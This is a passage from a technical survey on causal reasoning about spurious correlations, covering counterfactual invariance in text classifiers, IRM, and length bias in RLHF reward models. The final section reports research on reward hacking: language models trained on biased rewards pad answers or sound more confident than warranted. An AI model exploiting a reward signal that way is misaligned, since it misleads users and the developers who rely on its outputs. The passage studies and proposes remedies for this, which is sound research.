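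Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a 2025 extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions do affect its environment. Another 2025 result shows that an agent that can achieve many multi-step goals in one fixed environment must have learned approximately how its actions change that environment. In both results, as in Richens and Everitt's, the agent knows which task or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that have to work this out from their own observations, so whatever they know about the current environment must be in their memory.

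## Which words in a text should affect a classifier

The methods for colored digits compare several environments. With text, researchers often have only one dataset, but they can change something in a sentence that should not matter and see whether the prediction changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two models that might fail such a test.

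One model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes its prediction, although a negative review can be as helpful as a positive one. The other predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a film. Replacing the comedy actor "Adam Sandler" with the romance actor "Hugh Grant" changes its prediction, although the reviewer's opinion is the same.

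The causal graphs run in opposite directions:

- review text → helpful votes
- reviewer's opinion (the stars) → review text

Readers vote after reading the review, so the first model predicts an effect from its cause. This is called the causal direction. The film model works in the anti-causal direction, because it infers the writer's opinion from the words that opinion led them to write.

### Independence overall or within each label

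Let Z be the attribute that should not matter, here sentiment for the product reviews and genre for the film reviews. X(z) is the text the reviewer would have written if Z had been z and nothing else had differed. A model that predicts f(x) for a text x is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. If Z is a person's sex, this is counterfactual fairness.

Nobody observes both versions of a review, so ordinary data cannot confirm counterfactual invariance. But invariance has consequences that one can check, and these depend on the graph. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. Call this part W, and suppose that Z and the label also have a common cause U:

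- product reviews: W → label ← U → Z
- film reviews: W ← label ← U → Z

In the product graph, the label is a collider, so W and Z are independent. An invariant model's predictions should therefore have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. In the film graph, the path is open until we condition on the label, so the predictions should be independent of genre only among films with the same rating.

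Training a model to meet the wrong condition can make it discard useful information. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of romantic comedy and horror reviews, and 80% of the romantic comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews are positive. A perfect classifier meets the condition within each label because it classifies every review correctly, whatever the genre. A classifier that meets the overall condition has to predict "positive" equally often for both genres, so at least 20% of its predictions will be wrong.

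The opposite mistake can rule out an invariant model. Suppose that all book reviews are positive, all other reviews are negative, and half of each kind are detailed. The probability that readers find a review helpful is 10%, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and another 40 if it is about a book. Among the helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are detailed. A model that uses only detail ignores sentiment, as it should, but violates the condition within each label.

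The right condition also depends on the source of the correlation. If sentiment and helpfulness are correlated because of how the reviews were selected, the path is W → label → selection ← Z. Conditioning on selection opens this path, and conditioning on the label blocks it. The classifier's prediction should then be independent of sentiment within each label, even though the text causes the label. This also requires that the parts of the text affected by sentiment add nothing to predicting the label once W and Z are known.

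### Training with the matching condition

Veitch and colleagues tested both conditions on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, with a penalty for predictions that depended on Z, either overall or within each label.

In one test, the researchers attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", so that the suffix correlated with the reviewer's rating. This task is anti-causal, so the penalty within each label is the right one. When the researchers swapped the suffixes, a model trained with this penalty changed its predicted label for 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and a strong overall penalty made the model much less accurate.

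A more natural test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. One set of models predicted helpfulness, and another predicted whether the product was tagged "Clothing", which is anti-causal because the product affects what people write about it. The matching penalty made both kinds of model less sensitive to the swaps, but the overall penalty made the clothing models more sensitive.

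The matching penalty also helped when the correlation changed. In the training data, positive sentiment went with a helpful label only 30% of the time. When this rose to 80% in the test data, a helpfulness model trained without a penalty did worse than guessing. Models trained with the matching penalty did better on this test data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

The helpfulness labels were partly artificial. To control the correlation, Veitch and colleagues required different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. Sentiment therefore affected the label directly, with no common cause. The label is still a collider between W and sentiment in that graph, so the same condition applies.

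### What the conditions leave open

A model can satisfy the right independence condition and still change its predictions when a name is changed. Suppose a model would call half of all reviews positive if they mentioned Sandler and negative if they mentioned Grant, and would do the opposite for the other half. It would call 50% of reviews positive for either actor, yet swapping the names would change every prediction. Fawkes and Evans (*Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, 2023) prove that no set of independences limits how often a prediction would change. Such perfect balance is unlikely to arise by accident, which may be why the penalties worked in practice, but researchers still need to test models on edited texts.

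The direction of causation can also be unclear. Some reviewers choose a rating and then justify it, while others work out their rating as they write. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell the two apart using a finding from psychology. Quick judgments of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. They therefore assumed the text came first if the rating was closer to the average sentiment of all the sentences, and the rating came first if it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

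Nobody asked the reviewers about the order, and a measure unrelated to it could also split the reviews about evenly. But if real datasets do mix the two directions, neither condition is right for all the data.

Even someone who knows the causal graph has to decide whether the classifier should be invariant. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment must ignore this extra detail, even if using it would improve predictions everywhere. Veitch and colleagues write that deciding whether such a dependence is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement". For example, a classifier that fills in missing ratings on a website might reasonably use genre, but a researcher comparing how much reviewers liked horror films and comedies would not want the classifier to assume the answer from the genre.

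### Punctuation and negation

Some words affect the right answer but cannot determine it alone. This is common in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For MNLI, a large dataset for this task, workers received a sentence and a label and wrote a second sentence that fit the label. They often wrote contradictions by adding a word like "not", so models learned to associate negation with contradiction.

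Veitch and colleagues treated negation as an attribute that should not matter. The penalty within each label greatly improved accuracy for the combination of label and negation on which the model did worst, while the overall penalty did not help. But Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that even a person needs to see the "not" to answer correctly. They distinguish such features from irrelevant ones with two probabilities:

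- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that have the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that putting in the feature would produce the label.

The sentence "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other director's name, so the probability of necessity (PN) of "Spielberg" is 0. Replacing "Nolan" with "Spielberg" in "Nolan's new film is dull" leaves the sentence negative, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) of "Spielberg" in that sentence is also 0.

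The sentence "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". If "also", "soon", "probably" and "never" are equally likely replacements for "not", the PN of "not" is 3/4, because only "never" preserves the contradiction. If the second sentence were "The differential will soon grow", changing "soon" to "not" would produce a contradiction, so the PS in this context is 1. But if the sentences are "A woman is walking her dog" and "The dog is very hungry", changing "very" to "not" produces no contradiction, so the PS is 0.

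Joshi and colleagues therefore average both probabilities over many contexts. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its average PS, and admit that this may make every feature in language somewhat spurious. PN distinguishes irrelevant features from those a model needs. They estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature in 20 examples, which they labeled themselves. PN was about 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. Although the sample is small, punctuation scored far below the other two.

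The disagreement about negation arises partly because the two groups consider different interventions. Veitch and colleagues imagine a worker who has to write a contradiction but is less inclined to use negation, and so might write "will shrink" instead of "will not grow". The label stays the same, so the prediction should too. Joshi and colleagues imagine deleting "not" from the finished sentence, which usually changes the right answer. A perfect classifier would respond to the deletion and still meet the condition within each label.

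The distinction also affects which remedies work. Joshi and colleagues added "!!" to some MNLI examples and trained models on data in which neither "!!" nor word overlap was correlated with the label. Models trained only on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it. Models trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, where the answer often depends on world knowledge. Removing information about overlap from a model's internal representation sharply reduced its accuracy on the hardest cases, while removing information about "!!" made little difference.

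### Whether every informative word is an artifact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the much stricter view that every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious in a language understanding task. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They say that in a proper test of understanding, each label should be equally likely given any single word.

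They concede that a system meant only to classify reviews accurately should use the word "amazing". Their objection applies when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues also model how such correlations arise. Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally likely to contain "amazing", but whoever collects them rejects a negative review containing it with probability r. Among the remaining reviews with the word, the share that are positive is:

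1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1 this is 52.6%, which a strict test could distinguish from 50% only after the word had appeared thousands of times. The test statistic is about 0.5 after 100 appearances and 5.3 after 10,000, and it must reach about 5 if the test corrects for checking 28,000 words. Larger datasets therefore reveal more artifacts, and collecting more reviews in the same way does not remove them.

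Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive. "Pizza" is then correlated with positive sentiment, but changing "The pizza was delicious" to "The sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive.

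The opposite can happen too. Suppose a dataset contains these phrases equally often:

| | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| was delicious | positive |
| wasn't disappointing | positive |
| was disappointing | negative |
| wasn't delicious | negative |

Each word appears once with each label, so no word is correlated with sentiment. Yet changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", always reverses the sentiment. This violates faithfulness, because each word's effects cancel out across the dataset.

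The example also shows how easily data can violate Gardner and colleagues' criterion. People usually praise food by calling it delicious, seldom by saying it wasn't disappointing. If 90% of both positive and negative reviews avoid negation, then 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive, even with unbiased data collection. The criterion requires a greater number of exact balances in languages with more grammatical constructions.

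Gardner and colleagues' criterion makes sense for a test that a model should not be able to pass by spotting words, but it includes far too many words to be a list of what a working classifier should ignore. It includes "amazing", for example, even though the word is one of the causes of the label if a reader assigns it, and few reviewers use the word to express dislike. Eisenstein proposes looking for words like "pizza" that are correlated with the label but would not change it. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task, since the correlations alone do not distinguish "pizza" from "delicious".

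### Finding unintended features by editing texts

Researchers have started to automate the search. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models for most of it:

1. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
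3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning for the task, and a second model checks the edits. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

On MNLI the search found ten patterns, including the known ones involving negation and word overlap. The edits showed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio with the label was about 10. A model may therefore not use a pattern even when it correlates strongly with the label in the training data.

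The method also worked on online comments, where classifiers tend to associate mentions of certain groups of people with toxicity. It found six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. Using the patterns to rebalance the data and retrain BERT's last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 59% to 72%. An earlier result with hand-labeled groups was about the same.

In film reviews, the search found sentiment words that were strongly correlated with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough data to test 5 of these words on one dataset and 8 on another, and removing them had no significant effect on BERT's predictions. This suggests that BERT did not depend on those particular words, although the test used only one trained model per dataset. It doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words, because an edit that removes "amazing" but keeps the review positive has to leave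 or add other signs of approval, which BERT can use.

In a check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can still change other things about the text, and the method often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may exaggerate any one pattern's importance. The search also misses features that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic or style.

Some edits are hard to define. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of changing a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but "congress" should become "parliament" only if the writer's country affects the subject as well as the spelling. People who have to rewrite a contradiction without negation may also use another stock phrase instead, which creates a new unintended feature.

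### Invariance training with three sources of correlation

Researchers who do have several environments can use IRM on text, to penalize features whose relation to the label varies. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether it matters how the unintended correlation arises. They created correlations in three ways:

- The label determined which meaningless word they inserted into the text.
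- A hidden common cause affected both the label and the inserted feature.
- They selected examples in which an existing feature, such as the length of a film description, tended to match the label.

The strength of the correlation differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test data. The tasks were to predict whether a book review was helpful, the topic of a news article, and the genre of a film from a description of its plot. Test accuracy rose in all nine cases:

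| Ordinary training → IRM | Helpfulness | News topic | Film genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes the feature | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| Common cause | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| Selection | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

On data like the training data, IRM was 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the source of the correlation matters less than whether its strength varies between environments while the rest of the task stays the same.

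The environments were designed to meet this requirement. In the common-cause experiments, only the link between the common cause and the inserted feature varied. When the common cause's effect on the label varied instead, IRM failed.

The proportions of the labels also stayed the same, which matters in the anti-causal direction. Suppose a word appears in 60% of romance descriptions and 20% of thriller descriptions in every environment. If the genres are equally common, a description containing the word has a 75% chance of being for a romance. If only 10% of the films are romances, the chance is 25%. IRM may therefore penalize a good feature because the mix of films has changed.

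Grunenwald and colleagues also used an existing correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% when the correlation reversed. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are hard to tell apart, accuracy rose from 8% to only 47%.

Actors' names were harder to handle, perhaps because the language model had already learned something about them. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones, then tested the models on three versions of each review:

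| | Ordinary training | IRM with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the names but also less accurate on reviews without them. By these figures, ordinary training is more accurate on reviews with an inserted name unless the name is misleading in more than about 60% of them.

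## Answer length in reward models for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model favors long answers, the language model learns to write long answers, whether or not readers benefit. Mistakes in a reward model therefore have a larger effect than those of a classifier that relies on an actor's name, which may misjudge film reviews but doesn't change how people write them.

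### How a reward model learns from choices

Raters see a prompt x with two answers, y and y′, and choose one. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, makes the probability of each choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is a neural network that computes r. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing:

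−Σ log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the differences between those scores, so choices between answers to the same prompt don't determine how an answer to one prompt compares with an answer to another.

The formula does not include raters' reasons for their choices, so if they choose the longer answer more often than not, a score that rises with length will usually fit those choices better than one that ignores length. *RRM* (2024) found that chosen answers were longer on average than rejected ones in three widely used datasets. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their automated search on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and found that length predicted the label even in a part designed to have neutral labels.

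*A Long Way to Go* (2023) balanced the data so that chosen answers were shorter than rejected ones as often as they were longer, but on one dataset the reward model still favored length. An analysis by Moya and colleagues, which *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarizes, may explain why. It traces reliance on an unintended feature to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected answers, and to the feature's correlation with real quality. Balancing directly addresses only the average difference.

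### Three graphs for the same choices

At least three causal graphs could explain why longer answers win:

- **Common cause:** length ← writer's skill → content → choice
- **Useful detail:** thoroughness → length → content → choice
- **Taste for length:** length → choice

In the common-cause graph, skilled writers write longer and more accurate answers, but the extra length doesn't help the reader. In the useful-detail graph, length is a mediator, because a writer who wants to be thorough needs room for the details that raters value. In the last graph, raters like long answers because they are long.

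Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and also say which answer has the better content. These are invented results:

| | Pairs | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer rated better in content | 500 | 350 (70%) |
| Content rated equal | 500 | 250 (50%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The common-cause graph fits if a more skilled writer wrote the longer answer in half of the pairs. The useful-detail graph fits if the extra length added something useful in half of the pairs and only repetition in the rest. Even if the content was equally good in every pair, the taste graph fits if half of the raters like length, and so choose the longer answer more often and rate its content higher.

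More choices of the same kind would not help, but two experiments would. In one, the same writer produces a longer version of an answer. In the other, somebody pads the answer with repetition. If raters then compare each new version with the original, the longer one should win this often:

| | Same writer writes more | Somebody adds repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 50% | 50% |
| Useful detail | 60% | 50% |
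| Taste for length | 60% | 60% |

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, ran similar experiments with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers it wrote when asked for detail beat its ordinary answers, which beat its concise ones. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost. These results favor the useful-detail graph, at least for GPT-4's judgments. But a threefold repetition looks like a malfunction, so a judge could penalize it and still mildly favor ordinary padding. Human raters may also differ from GPT-4. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose a long-winded answer where people chose the concise one.

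A reward model can give weight to length even if raters don't care about it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a common cause U of content quality C and length L. Preference depends only on content, as 2C plus noise, but the reward model sees only a noisy measure of content. If C and L each equal U plus noise, the measure is C plus further noise, and all these sources of variation have variance 1, the best linear prediction of preference is:

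1.2 × measured content + 0.4 × length

Length gets a positive weight because it provides information about content that the noisy measure misses. This weight helps rank existing answers, but a language model trained on the score can gain 0.4 points for each unit of padding without improving the content. Acting on the prediction makes it fail, as in the example of asthma and intensive care.

### What the developer wants to reward

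If skill is the common cause, the reward should not depend on length once it accounts for content. The simulation removes length's contribution, so padding earns no extra reward. This is correct there because the simulation was designed so that length has no effect.

If longer answers contain more useful detail, removing length's entire effect on the reward would also remove the reward for that detail. A developer who wants thorough answers should keep that effect. A developer building a voice assistant might prefer short answers even if they omit something useful, and could use path-specific effects to exclude the path through length.

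If raters like length for its own sake, a reward model that favors long answers has learned their preferences correctly. Whether the developer should adjust the model depends on whether the goal is to please people like these raters or to give accurate answers.

Hu and colleagues propose comparing only answers of similar length, so that length does not "confound" the evaluation. But by their own account, length affects the result mainly by adding information, which makes length a mediator. Their comparison is a reasonable measure of quality apart from whatever a longer answer adds, but it doesn't measure the total benefit to the reader.

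The effect of length is easier to isolate in school mathematics, because one can shorten or extend a solution without making it wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses such problems and requires only that equally correct solutions receive the same reward regardless of length. By this standard, an older reward model favored wordy answers, while newer ones could overcorrect and penalize them. *CoLD* (2025) studies models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Its causal graph has separate arrows from correctness and length to the score, and it estimates length's contribution and subtracts it.

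*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead penalizes a reward model during training if its scores depend on length, much as Veitch and colleagues did to encourage counterfactual invariance. Stronger penalties led the model to rank shorter answers higher, but a developer could not tell from that change alone whether the model had stopped rewarding padding or stopped rewarding detail. The method did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

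### When preferences reveal causes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and two answers as a treatment and the rater's choice as its outcome. They give three assumptions under which the recorded choices show what raters would choose if a researcher assigned the texts:

- The recorded choice is the one the rater would make when assigned those texts.
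- No unmeasured factor affects both which texts a rater sees and what the rater prefers.
- Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset contains every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the last assumption with two others. A limited set of features, such as correctness and tone, must capture everything about the texts that affects the reward, and every combination of those features must be possible. Even this is hard to achieve, because complete answers are rarely succinct and the data therefore contain little evidence about how raters would compare a short, complete answer with a long, incomplete one.

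The assumption about unmeasured factors can fail when people write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers because of their training. Expertise is then a common cause of the texts and the choices:

- answers ← prompt ← expertise → choice

The comparison may still be sound among people who ask a given question, since conditioning on the prompt blocks this path. The error comes from applying the experts' preferences to everyone else, such as a worried patient who asks the same question. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would remove the arrow from expertise to prompt. But experts and patients would still want different answers, and a reward model that averaged over them might suit neither.

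One of the paper's experiments measures what happens when two desirable features are strongly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated choices from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following 3/4. They then varied the correlation between the two in the training data:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
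|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The model trained on data with no correlation lost about 5 points, so the test with a negative correlation was probably harder for any model. But the model trained with the strongest correlation lost almost 7 points more. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. With enough data, a model could in principle separate the two features at any of these levels, and the experiment shows how much accuracy drops with a realistic amount.

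The other experiment concerns confounding by the rater's aim. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters judged which answer was more helipful and others which was less harmful, and the two groups had different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added artificial labels, so that every pair of answers had a judgment for both aims. They varied how often the aim matched the type of prompt and trained three reward models, all of which were given the aim.

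When aim and prompt type always matched in training, all three models were just under 55% accurate on mismatched cases, not much better than guessing. Adding mismatched cases to the training data helped all of them. A model with a separate output for each aim did better than one that received the aim as an extra input. The best model also had a penalty for encoding the aim in its internal representation. Ordinary data doesn't include people's aims, so developers would have to ask users for their reasons or infer their aims from other information about them.

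Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better architectures can help only to a limited extent, and they call for controlled variation of the answers. A developer could have writers produce short and long versions of an answer with the same facts, then assign the versions to raters at random. This would help separate the three graphs. But if raters do prefer longer answers, a perfect experiment would confirm that length causes their choices, and the developer would still have to decide whether to reward it.

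### Where methods get their causal knowledge

Several recent methods are designed to make reward models depend only on the causes of quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents one called CROME. A language model lists attributes as causes of quality, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model is trained to prefer the better version. It is also trained to score pairs of answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question.

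On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, CROME reached 87.8% accuracy with one base model, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for the method in *RRM*, which also adds artificial comparisons. Most of the gain over *RRM* came from safety and reasoning. CROME sometimes did worse on difficult chat questions, scoring 61.7% against 64.8% with another base model. It also did better under 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that should not affect the score.

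CROME's causal graph assumes that true quality does not depend on length once the named attributes are fixed. The paper's theoretical result also assumes that the causal attributes do not affect the unintended ones. The second assumption is doubtful for length, since adding a missing step to a solution makes it longer and, according to the paper, length can change with clarity. The pairs with unrelated questions are meant to address this by training the model not to reward length when neither answer is relevant, but a model could learn that and still favor length among relevant answers.

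In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a model proposes biases that might explain a reward model's choices. The method rewrites the rejected answer to add one of these biases, then trains the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. *Selective Tie Learning* chooses which tied pairs to train on by estimating how much each would change the reward model's reliance on an unintended feature. Both methods need a way to decide which features are unintended.

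*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a reward model that splits its representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the part the paper calls causal. A second predictor is trained to predict people's choices from the other part, while the network is trained to make those predictions fail.

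The method uses only the choices to decide what goes in the causal part, so "causal" here means useful for predicting the choices. If length predicts them, the method encourages the network to put length in the causal part. Lin and colleagues' result about colored digits also applies here, because it is impossible to tell from pooled data which predictive features are the right ones.

CausalRM nevertheless performed well. On mathematics datasets it had not trained on, it picked the preferred answer 85.6% of the time, against 83.0% for the standard model. The researchers also added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the chosen one 94% of the time. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both, the standard model scored 11.4 points lower than when trained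 on clean data, and CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower. The causal graph does not explain this success, because the phrase strongly predicted the chosen answer in training. CausalRM's limit on how much information the causal part can hold may have helped.

Its scores also barely changed with length, while the other models gave longer mathematical answers lower scores. But this test used only chosen answers and did not compare long and short solutions to the same problem. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, and the training choices do not determine how scores compare across problems.

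People can also supply the causal knowledge by giving reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a method called ReCouPLe. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and within a given task the larger cube was always the same color during training. Each preference came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". ReCouPLe represents the reason as a direction in the network's internal space and trains the network to account for the preference by differences along that direction.

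When the researchers trained on two tasks and then swapped the colors, a model without reasons predicted the preference correctly 60% of the time in the picking task, compared with 82% for ReCouPLe. ReCouPLe still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. With four tasks, it did slightly worse than the model without reasons in one of them.

The reasons in these experiments were artificial and always true. A rater who likes long answers may sincerely say that the longer one is "more thorough", and the method would then treat a preference for length as a judgment about content.

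### What happened when researchers penalized length

A simpler approach is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model from Meta's Llama family against a recent reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran each version four times. The averages changed as follows:

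| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favor confident answers, so training pushes the model to sound more certain.

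The experiment establishes the total effect of the penalty but not how the penalty produced it. Some of the words the penalty removed may have helped the model work out the answer, so accuracy could have fallen even without a change in confidence. The experiment also tested only one small model with one reward model.

The paper also tests a published correction that removes the overall trend between length and reward. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most recent models now favored shorter ones. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original preference for or against length. As in Simpson's paradox, a correlation near zero in the pooled data hid a different correlation within prompts. The correlation within prompts is the one that matters, because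 the language model chooses among answers to the prompt it has received.

### Why a fixed test cannot certify the correction

Developers usually check a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

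The reason is that the result depends on the language model that goes into training. In the standard theory, the trained model produces answer y with a probability proportional to:

(starting model's probability of y) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here β controls how far training can move from the starting model. Suppose the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing a weight of g from length then changes the average of any other feature by −g/β times that feature's covariance with length. With g/β = 1 and invented covariances, the same correction can have four different results:

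| Covariance of length with accuracy | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | success |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | improvement with a new bias |
| +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | overcorrection |

If other models wrote the answers in the test set, the test set and all scores based on it are the same in all four cases. The covariances are properties of the starting model, so a developer can learn them only from that model's own answers.

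Lamparth and colleagues' remedy is to examine what the language model writes after training. A developer would train it once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, or at least use each reward to pick the best of many sampled answers, then compare true quality and every other unintended feature in the two sets of answers. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users), and repeating the test with a starting model from a different family. It proves that these measurements are enough to tell the four results apart.

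None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this evidence. Five showed true quality falling in some setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported better answers after training but did not track the other unintended features. The remaining 13 did not measure true quality after training. Many of these corrections may still have worked, since missing evidence does not show that a bias moved to another feature.

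The remedy covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues say that it can certify "no substitution within the measured panel", but a bias could still move to a feature that nobody measured. Because the remedy compares averages, it would also miss a model that became overconfident on some questions and too hesitant on others. Someone must also decide which features are unintended, and preference data alone cannot fully determine this. Length is hard to classify because it can improve an answer by making it more complete but can also reflect padding.

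The hardest part may be measuring true quality. Developers can count correct answers to trivia questions, but for advice or essays they would probably have to ask raters again, and a preference for longer answers could distort those ratings too.
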